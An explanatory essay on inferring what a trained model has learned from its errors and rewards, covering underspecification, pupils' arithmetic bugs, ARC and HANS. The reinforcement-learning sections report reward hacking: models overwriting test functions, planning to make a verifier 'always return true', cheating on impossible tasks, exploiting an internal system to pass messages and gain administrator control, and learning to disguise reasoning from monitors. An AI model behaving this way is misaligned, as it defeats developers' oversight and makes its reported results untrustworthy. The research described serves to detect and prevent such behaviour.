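After training a language model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it on prompts with chosen answers. The loss on those answers is ambiguous in the same way as the loss on general text, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. There is no chosen answer for the model to imitate. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a command line, may take hundreds of steps before the grader scores the result.

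An attempt can now be wrong in two senses, because it can fail at the task or fail to earn a reward. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks:

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task | 600 | 20 |
| Did not do the task | 100 | 280 |

The training log shows a success rate of 70%. A developer who reads all 300 unrewarded attempts will find 280 real failures and 20 good solutions that the grader rejected, but will miss the 100 attempts that earned a reward without doing the task. Training will make such attempts more common. Like the husky in snow that an annotator labelled "wolf", they are not counted as errors. The developer therefore needs to read rewarded attempts too. A random sample of 50 of the 700 would contain about seven that did not do the task.

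Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way that the developers did not intend. *Steering RL Training* describes a simple case in which the grader checks each program by calling a function named run_tests(), and the model can overwrite that function instead of solving the problem.

Two techniques can estimate how often this happens without anyone reading the attempts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* scores each attempt with both an exploitable grader and a secure one, and tracks the gap between them. If a secure grader approved only the 600 real solutions in the example above, the gap would be 10 percentage points. The other technique is to set impossible tasks, where any success must be false. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems,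 and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which was added after earlier tests gave no warning of serious misbehaviour.

A flawed grader does not always lead to reward hacking. EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning, and its models learned to exploit the grader very slowly or not at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

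### Wrongly rewarded attempts in real training runs

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fault in a grader through several generations of models. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average other response.

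To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. One of the reward signals, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, gave higher scores to the outputs with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Like matching pictures by label, comparing outputs for the same task prevents differences between tasks from being mistaken for the effect of mentioning the creatures on the score. Examining the failed attempts would have helped little, since an answer can mention a goblin and still be good.

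The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. When developers reuse a model's outputs as training answers, behavior that a grader mistakenly rewarded becomes part of the labels.

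*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects more serious cases. During an OpenAI training run, a model planned in its reasoning to make a verification function "always return true"; OpenAI published that reasoning in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed.

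Rogero also reports that the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming test. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. These attempts were made in a test, not in training, and the figure depends on a language model's judgement. But it shows that a pass rate may reveal little about how a model passed.

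A large training run produces far too many attempts for people to read, so laboratories also use software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Some were to stay paused until people could review them. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Rogero explains that when developers include a monitor of the model's written reasoning in the reward, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

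### Emergent misalignment

A model may learn more from its training data than the labels show, even when every label is the one the developer meant to use. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

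In this dataset, a training-set error would be an answer where the model failed to reproduce the insecure code. A low loss shows that the model has learned to write such code, but not whether it will behave badly elsewhere. A model can also learn to write insecure code from the educational version of the dataset without becoming misaligned. To detect the misalignment, someone has to ask the model about something other than code.

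The loss does give some indication of the size of the effect once people know it exists. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on different narrow datasets. In most cases, lower training loss went with more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They also varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice, hoping to find a model that had learned the advice equally well with less harm elsewhere. They found no meaningful exception to this pattern.

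Later work has shown that insecure code is only one of many possible causes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports had the same effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It also notes that a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a test that uses only such requests could miss the problem.

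Training answers may not need to be harmful to make a model misaligned. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted answers or the most downvoted ones. Both made the models more misaligned, though the downvoted answers did so more. This is possibly because any further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues saw no such effect when they trained models on secure code.

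The damage also varies by question. Zhang and colleagues report harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 for different questions, as judged by language models. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores after the narrow fine-tuning from the models' internal activity on each question beforehand. These predictions are useful for choosing what to test and don't require any training errors.

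Rewarded cheating can generalise too. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments with known flaws. The model went on to take much more harmful actions to get a high score, yet appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute report some misalignment from reward hacking outside a company's production training.

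### Reading preference data before training

If training errors can't reveal these side effects, a developer can look for them in the data before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does this for preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so an error would be a pair where the model still favours the rejected answer.

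Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to things people can describe, such as web links or refusals. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The method groups pairs by topic and compares a feature's average score inside each group with its average outside.

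Suppose that in 1,000 pairs about sensitive subjects, links appear only in the chosen answer 300 times and only in the rejected answer 100 times. The average is (300 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.20. If the average is 0.05 in the rest of the data, perhaps because chosen answers tend to be longer, the difference is 0.15. We would therefore predict that training will teach the model to add links when a sensitive subject comes up.

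Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used public dataset. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which makes predictions for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of only 0.58, partly because many of these kinds each make up about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself and measured the outcome with the same features as the prediction, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts.

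Some of what the model learned from Dolci was clearly unwanted. In many pairs, the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests after training. Other groups of pairs taught it to flatter people who proposed speculative physics, or to add links, almost always invented ones, to answers on sensitive subjects. None of this would appear in a list of training errors, because the model was learning to prefer the answers marked as chosen.

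Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent the model from learning these behaviours. For harmful requests, the most reliable method was to change the reward from r to r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. This improved refusals fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the best available method reduced each of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

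One of the other three behaviours was writing fan fiction with questionable content. Training still increased this behaviour after the matching examples were removed from the preference data. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour at that stage, and that related examples in the preference data were enough to strengthen it.

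## How many different learned rules fit the same errors?

Bhalla and colleagues started from training data and predicted what a model would learn. A developer with a finished model and a record of its errors must instead infer the rule from the model's answers, and usually several rules fit. The number depends on whether the developer has the full list of errors or only totals, and on which combinations of features occur in the training set.

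### The argument from error

Suppose two students take a test of ten questions with four options each, and both get seven right. There are 3,240 different answer sheets with exactly three mistakes, but only one with none. If the two students hand in identical sheets, they probably share a misunderstanding, or one copied from the other.

Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, call this the argument from error. They showed photographs of the area around a person's eyes to 400 people and, in repeated sessions, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which of four words best described the person's state of mind. Some of the photographs were upside down. The pattern of correct answers was moderately similar in every comparison, whether between people and the model or between upright and upside-down faces. The errors were more informative, because people made much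 the same mistakes whichever way up the face was and GPT-4o did not. When GPT-4o misjudged an upright threatening face, it chose "angry", as people did. When the face was upside down, it tended to choose "scared", the mistake people were least likely to make. GPT-4o also scored below chance on upside-down faces, but that score alone could reveal only that something had gone wrong, not what the problem was.

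The wolf-and-dog model has only two possible answers, so it can be wrong about a given picture in only one way. We therefore learn about its rule from which pictures it gets wrong. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 pictures out of 1,000, so a model that fails on exactly the 50 exceptions to the snow rule is very unlikely to have done so by chance.

### Pupils with faulty subtraction procedures

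The classic use of this argument is John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's 1978 study of 1,325 pupils, which Schoenfeld (1982) summarises in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*. Brown and Burton suspected that pupils get many subtraction answers wrong because they perfectly follow a faulty procedure. They called such a fault a bug.

To work out 1,300 − 522 = 778, a pupil has to subtract 2 from 0 in the units column, so they need to borrow, but the tens digit is also 0. The correct method is to take 1 from the 3, change the tens digit to 9, and change the units digit to 10. Pupils with one bug change the tens digit to 9 but forget to take 1 from the 3. Pupils with another bug take 1 from the 3 but change the tens digit to 10 instead of 9.

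| Procedure | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 − 5 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 778 |
| Takes nothing from the 3 | 13 − 5 = 8 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 878 |
| Writes 10 instead of 9 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 788 |

A pupil with either bug loses the same mark, but the digits of their answers show which bug they have. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) require a diagnosis to predict which questions the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits they will write, and to account for the answers to a whole test. This makes it hard to mistake a few random slips for a bug.

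On the 1978 study's 15-question test, more than 20% of the answer sheets matched one of the hypothesised bugs on every question, and about another 20% came close. One group of 107 pupils had a bug in borrowing from zero and got all six questions that required such borrowing wrong. Before the analysis, the data showed only that these pupils had scored 60%.

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. For 923 + 481 he wrote 114, and for 27,493 + 1,509 he wrote 28,991. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. The same mistake explains his answer of 3,191 to a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828. The teacher saw only that answer and concluded that he had trouble with word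 problems too.

Some pupils are less consistent. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half the children they analysed.

### Programs that reproduce errors

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) automated a similar diagnosis for ARC, a collection of much harder puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The example pairs serve as a training set, although the errors are on the new grid.

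The researchers start with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. They give it to a language model together with one wrong answer, and ask for changes to a few lines that would make the program produce that answer. They run each changed program and keep it only if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing a difference of a cell or two in larger grids. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent mistake matches a program that picks the rightmost shape instead, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

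This method reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong answers from people, after the researchers removed trivial errors such as likely mis-clicks. For the language models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, it reproduced 51.5% to 62.8%, depending on the model and its amount of reasoning. About half of the errors therefore match a rule that is close to the correct one. The rest may come from rules that a few changes to the program can't express, or from no consistent rule at all.

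A program that reproduces an error may not be the one the person or model followed. Brown and VanLehn had warned that if a correct procedure can be edited until it reproduces a bug, this may only reflect how expressive the notation is. The notation here does not easily fit everything, since trying all 16.7 million possible single-line changes reproduced only 25.8% of people's errors on one set of puzzles. But when LeGris and colleagues found a match for a human error, they typically found two different programs. They also tested the method on 148 errors they had generated with known programs. With enough changes allowed, it matched all but one of the errors, but it recovered the original program only about two thirds of the time. Otherwise it found a different program with the same effect, such as one that left out a step the original had applied to too few cells.

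### When the totals are the same

To see more exactly what a developer can and can't infer, suppose a second model tells wolves from dogs by their shape, but gets 5% of pictures wrong for reasons unrelated to the animal or the snow. The table compares its expected errors with the snow model's.

| Pictures | Number | Errors of the snow model | Expected errors of the shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
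| Wolf in snow | 475 | 0 | 23.75 |
| Wolf without snow | 25 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Dog in snow | 25 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Dog without snow | 475 | 0 | 23.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Both models are expected to misclassify 25 wolves and 25 dogs, an error rate of 5%, so a report that gave only the error rate and the confusion matrix could describe either. The shape model's actual total would vary by chance, usually between 43 and 57, but this variation doesn't help a developer who has to explain a total of 50.

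A developer with the list can tell the two models apart, because the snow model gets all 50 exceptions wrong and the shape model only about 2.5 of them. Three errors drawn at random are enough. If the model uses snow, all three must be exceptions. If it uses shape, each has a 5% chance of being an exception, so the chance that all three are is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Three exceptions therefore favour the snow rule by about 8,000 to 1.

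That figure holds only if the developer had snow in mind before looking at the pictures. Any three pictures have something in common, so a feature the developer picks after looking at them needs to be tested on others.

### When the lists are the same

Suppose every training picture with snow has a light patch at the bottom, and no other training picture does. A model that answers "wolf" whenever it detects a light patch there gives the same answers as the snow model on the whole training set, including the same 50 errors. The two rules give different answers for a husky on pale sand, but the training set contains no such picture.

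We can write the effect of the errors on a developer's opinion as

odds after seeing the errors = odds before × (probability of these errors under rule A / probability of these errors under rule B).

Three errors were enough to make the ratio between the snow rule and the shape model about 8,000, but the ratio between the snow rule and the light-patch rule is exactly 1, whether the developer reads three errors or all 50. A developer who thought the snow rule was three times as likely as the light-patch rule before reading the errors should still think so afterwards.

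The same problem occurs in subtraction. Suppose a pupil writes 143 − 28 = 125. Two bugs in Schoenfeld's list give this answer. The first is always taking the smaller digit from the larger, so the units are 8 − 3 = 5. The second is adding 10 to the 3 but forgetting to take 1 from the next column, so the units are 13 − 8 = 5. For 143 − 29, the first bug would give 126 and the second 124.

Brown and colleagues watched a team of teachers make this mistake in BUGGY, a game in which a computer simulates a pupil with a hidden bug. The computer's first example was 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit in the same column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. That rule gives 15 and 23 for the teachers' two sums. Adding up all the digits gives the same answers, since 1 + 8 + 6 = 15 and 4 + 3 + 7 + 9 = 23. The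 teachers then had to predict the computer's answer to 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the computer's answer was 15, the sum of the digits. The teachers had tried only sums much like the first example, and the two rules give the same answer for all three.

### Counting the rules

With a few yes-or-no features, we can count exactly how many rules a training set leaves open. The wolf and dog pictures have three: the animal's shape, snow and a light patch. These can combine in eight ways, but only four occur in the training set.

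| Shape | Snow | Light patch | Training pictures | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | yes | yes | 475 | wolf |
| Wolf | no | no | 25 | dog (error) |
| Dog | yes | yes | 25 | wolf (error) |
| Dog | no | no | 475 | dog |
| Wolf | yes | no | 0 | unknown |
| Wolf | no | yes | 0 | unknown |
| Dog | yes | no | 0 | unknown |
| Dog | no | yes | 0 | unknown |

A rule that uses only these features assigns "wolf" or "dog" to each of the eight rows, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The model's answers on the training set determine four rows. Each of the other four can still be either, which leaves 2^4 = 16 rules. All 16 produce the same 50 errors and the same 950 correct answers. They include the snow rule, the light-patch rule, "wolf if there is snow and a light patch", and a rule that uses the background when snow and a light patch are both present or both absent, and the animal's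 shape otherwise. This last rule would do quite well on pictures that usually have only one of the two.

A developer who reads only the errors has even less information. The errors determine the rule's output for only two rows, and the other six rows could go either way, which leaves 2^6 = 64 possible rules. One of these labels every wolf a dog and every dog a wolf. It fits all 50 errors, and only the model's correct answers rule it out.

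In general, if there are k yes-or-no features and m of their combinations occur in the training set, the number of rules that fit is

2^(2^k − m).

The number of rules that fit the same errors grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 1,024 possible combinations. If 200 of those combinations occur in the training set, about 10^248 rules fit. More photographs exclude rules only if they contain new combinations, so another thousand from the same source might exclude none. Real photographs contain far more than ten features, many of which nobody has named.

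### A hundred training runs with almost the same score

Even if many rules fit the same errors, training might always arrive at the same one. To find out, researchers have to train the same model repeatedly and compare the results on unusual inputs. A well-known experiment did this with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first.

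McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI use a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all of the second's words. The training set contains 2,158 examples that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get them right by adding a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

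A test called HANS can detect the shortcut because it includes many sentence pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. HANS has only two answers, "follows" and "does not follow", so random guessing would be right half the time.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the MultiNLI dataset. The runs differed only in the random starting parameters of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best runs on each test.

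| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held-out examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, all words shared and the second sentence follows | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
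| HANS, passive ("The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Runs that differ by about one percentage point on MultiNLI can differ by 66 points on a question that English speakers find trivial. One run treats the swapped sentence as equivalent to the original every time, while another classifies it correctly in two-thirds of cases.

A list of the MultiNLI errors would be only slightly more useful than the score. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 held-out examples, and all 100 runs got the same 526 examples wrong. Some of these have doubtful labels or require counting or knowledge of the world. In others, the two sentences share most of their words, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence for the word-overlap shortcut. That inference is reasonable for the runs as a group. But because every run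 makes these errors, we can't use them to tell which runs will handle swapped sentences well and which will always fail on them.

A later study, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that dividing the 100 models by their HANS scores on shared-word pairs gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by where their parameters lie. The models that do relatively well lie in one basin, a region of parameter settings with low loss, and the models that rely on shared words lie in another.

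The same problem occurs in models other than BERT. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 50 networks that learned to replace symbols. All were more than 99% accurate on ordinary test data, but on one unusual kind of input their accuracy ranged from close to zero to over 90%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found such models in areas including image recognition, medical imaging and genomics, and showed that the models can behave very differently when the data change.

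### Two ways to add on a clock

Models can also give the same answer to every possible input and still compute it differently. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers on a clock by turning through one angle and then the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some networks trained on this kind of addition instead use the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face.

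On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 1 and 5 is in the direction of 3, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. So does 9 + 9, because the count starts again after 12, and its halfway point is at 9, directly opposite 3. All pairs that add up to 6 have halfway points on the same line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line, so the network can use the line to find the answer. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, the halfway point is the centre, which is on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. Networks solve this problem by using several clocks that run at different speeds.

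Both mechanisms answer every sum correctly, so neither makes any errors to compare. Their probabilities can still differ, because a network that uses halfway points tends to be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Saving a model's probabilities as well as its answers can therefore help distinguish mechanisms, but only when those mechanisms produce different probabilities.

### Right answers from unintended rules

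Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for rival rules in language models using 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC built around ideas such as "inside" and "above". They asked each model for both its answer and the rule behind it, then judged whether the stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted all the examples, or one that didn't fit.

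In one puzzle, the solver should return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the colour codes that occurred least often, sorted them as numbers and took the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and also gave the right answer for the test grid.

The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which received the grids either as text or as pictures.

| Form of the puzzle | Correct answers | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Wrong answers with the intended rule |
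|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.6% | 27.2% | 9.4% |
| Pictures | 29.2% | 30.0% | 27.6% |

More than a quarter of o3's correct answers to the text puzzles came with a rule the designers had not intended. For people the figure was about 7%, but Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct answers. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no colour codes to sort.

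For 52.1% of its wrong answers to the text puzzles, o3 gave an unintended rule that, like the light-patch rule, fitted every example. Such a rule fails only on a new grid where the intended feature and the one the model used lead to different answers.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the opposite often happened, and o3 gave a wrong answer despite stating the intended rule. It stated that rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%, probably in part because it misread the grid in about half of them. These misreadings affect the model's outputs, so they are part of its learned rule. But a developer who assumed that every wrong answer meant o3 had missed the intended rule would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

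A model may not have used its stated rule to reach its answer, though o3's stated rule did match its answer in about 98% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. When Beger and colleagues ran o3 on 48 test grids three times, its overall accuracy hardly changed, but its stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% of cases.

LeGris and colleagues note that the best models now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles. That leaves fewer errors to study, but it doesn't show that unintended rules have become rarer, because an unintended rule that happens to fit the test also produces a high score.

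### Does a preference for simple rules settle the matter?

Most of the 16 rules for the wolf and dog pictures look contrived, such as "wolf if there is snow and either a light patch or a dog". If training favours simple rules, a developer can reasonably ignore such candidates. Only the snow rule and the light-patch rule use a single feature, so a strong preference for simplicity would leave only those two. The evidence that networks learn something close to a linear classifier before anything more complex supports the idea that training favours simple rules.

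The ARC puzzles also provide some support. On the set with hand-written solutions, the programs that LeGris and colleagues matched to people's errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct program. Some of this is due to the method, which can replace or remove lines but never add any, but the programs it matched to correct answers were only 5.2% shorter. Language models' errors also matched shorter programs, especially when the model had done less reasoning. However, the method probably misses errors that come from overcomplicated rules. The results are also only indirect evidence about what training does to a network, because people and models find the rules while solving a puzzle.

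Some rules that fit the examples are more complicated than they need to be. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver had to pick out one copy of a repeating pattern. o3 stated a five-step procedure that removed the background from each row, found the shortest repeating unit in what remained, and then did the same for the list of rows. The procedure worked on all the examples. To a person, this is much more complicated than "take one copy", but it may not be for o3, which received the puzzle as a picture but had to write its answer as rows of numbers.

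How simple an explanation is depends on the notation, even when people are explaining other people's errors. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* uses a short list of if-then rules to reinterpret the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed. A missing rule, or one from another kind of arithmetic, accounts for most of the pupils' faulty methods, and the paper presents this as the simpler explanation. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that the length of an error program depends on which of many equivalent versions of the correct program they start from.

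The 100 BERT runs are the most direct test of the reply, because they shared the same data, network and training procedure. If a preference for simplicity determined the rule, all 100 should have learned the same one, but they differed in how far they relied on shared words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that the network is equally likely to reach, so the starting parameters and the order of examples determine where each run ends up. The variation was limited, however. No run got more than 4% of the passive sentences right, and the average for swapped sentences was 19%. Something about the data and the network kept every run from fully learning how word order affects meaning.

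The type of network also affects how much the learned rule varies between training runs. In another experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in nearly every run. In other types, some copies strongly favoured one rule and some the other. A developer can check for this variation by training several copies and comparing them on unusual inputs. Agreement between the copies would show that the training procedure consistently favours one rule, but not which one.

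A preference for simple rules therefore wouldn't settle whether the wolf-and-dog model had learned to detect snow or the light patch. It might even favour the light patch, which a network can probably detect from the brightness of a few pixels. Most people who read the 50 errors would say the model had learned to detect snow. A photograph of a husky on pale sand would help to decide between the two rules.

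## How can an explanation drawn from errors be tested?

A developer who has read the wolf-and-dog model's 50 errors has a hypothesis about snow. The developer can test it in four main ways: predict which new pictures the model will get wrong, build pictures that separate snow from other features, change the training data and retrain, or look inside the model. The later tests usually take more work, but they can refute explanations that pass the earlier ones.

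### Predicting new errors

The simplest test is to write down a prediction and then run the model on new examples from the same source. If the snow hypothesis is right, the model should make about ten errors on 200 new photographs, all on wolves without snow or dogs in snow. If it gets half of those pictures right, or misclassifies many others, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. This test can refute patterns that arose by chance or from reading the errors without also reading the correct answers, as it did for many of the hypotheses that Johnson and colleagues checked.

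A numerical prediction is less likely to come true by luck. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many of the mistakes were "close carry" errors, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. In others, the model shifted one of the numbers by a few places. These two kinds accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

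Sorting mistakes into categories afterwards does not test an explanation, so Bie and colleagues proposed that each close carry goes wrong with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. The chance of getting n close carries right is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that the first mistake comes after exactly i successes is p(1 − p)ⁱ. If p is 2%, for example, the model would correctly answer 74% of sums with 15 close carries.

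The test used sums with exactly 15 close carries, with p chosen to match each model's overall error rate. The formula then predicted where the first mistake would occur. If models became less reliable as the answer grew longer, the first mistakes would come later than predicted. The predicted and actual positions often matched closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry.

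Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, predicted which carries would go wrong. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. To find the carry into the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, we can add the parts to the right of that column, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and divide by 100. The result is 1.51, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues suggest that the network represents this value with some random noise and then rounds it down. If so, the probability of a carry error is

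Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of the value after the decimal point, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. When the value is 1.51, noise of that size almost never changes the carry. For 162 + 283 + 353, the value is 1.98, and the formula gives a 34% chance of an error, usually a carry of 2 and an answer of 898 instead of 798. The curve fitted the rate of off-by-one errors well (R² = 0.80). But they estimated σ from the same errors, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction about new sums would be.

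The explanation doesn't extend to multiplication. When Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, the errors did not follow this pattern. In small Qwen models, most wrong digits in the lower columns were even when the correct digit was even, and odd when it was odd. An off-by-one carry would switch the digit between even and odd, so it can't have caused these mistakes. Off-by-one carries became more common only in the higher columns.

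New examples from the same source can't separate explanations that predict the same errors, such as the snow rule and the light-patch rule.

### Inputs that separate the candidate features

The table shows what four of the 16 rules that fit the wolf and dog pictures predict for the combinations of shape, snow and light patch that are missing from the training set.

| Rule | Wolf, snow, no patch | Wolf, patch, no snow | Dog, snow, no patch | Dog, patch, no snow |
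|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" if there is snow | wolf | dog | wolf | dog |
| "Wolf" if there is a light patch | dog | wolf | dog | wolf |
| "Wolf" if there are both | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Background if snow and patch agree, otherwise shape | wolf | wolf | dog | dog |

A husky on pale sand belongs in the last column. If the model answers "wolf", only the light-patch rule remains of these four, while "dog" rules out only that one. Testing the kind of picture in one column halves the number of possible rules, so the developer needs all four kinds to get from 16 to one. Even then, a feature that nobody has thought of may be responsible.

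Researchers often make such inputs by changing existing ones slightly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, a 2020 paper, defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs within a small distance of an original example, each with its correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. Suppose a developer takes pictures of a wolf and a husky, both in snow, and makes a second version of each that replaces the snow with grass. The snow model gets two of the four pictures right, so its accuracy is 50% and it isn't consistent on the set. That result refutes the idea that the model has learned the intended rule. To find out which rule it has learned, the developer has to check which feature its answers follow.

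Editing can introduce a new feature by accident. Replacing snow with grass also makes the picture darker and greener, and may leave visible edges around the animal. A sensible control is to replace the snow with snow from another photograph. If that changes the model's answer too, the editing itself may be the cause.

With text, researchers can often collect natural examples instead. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used short professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a single layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 62% of the time and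 gender 87% of the time.

We can work out from these figures what happened when the two features disagreed. Let a be the share of correct professions among male professors and female nurses, and b the share among male nurses and female professors. In the second pair of groups, a wrong profession is a match for gender, so

(a + b) / 2 = 61.9% and (a + 100% − b) / 2 = 87.4%.

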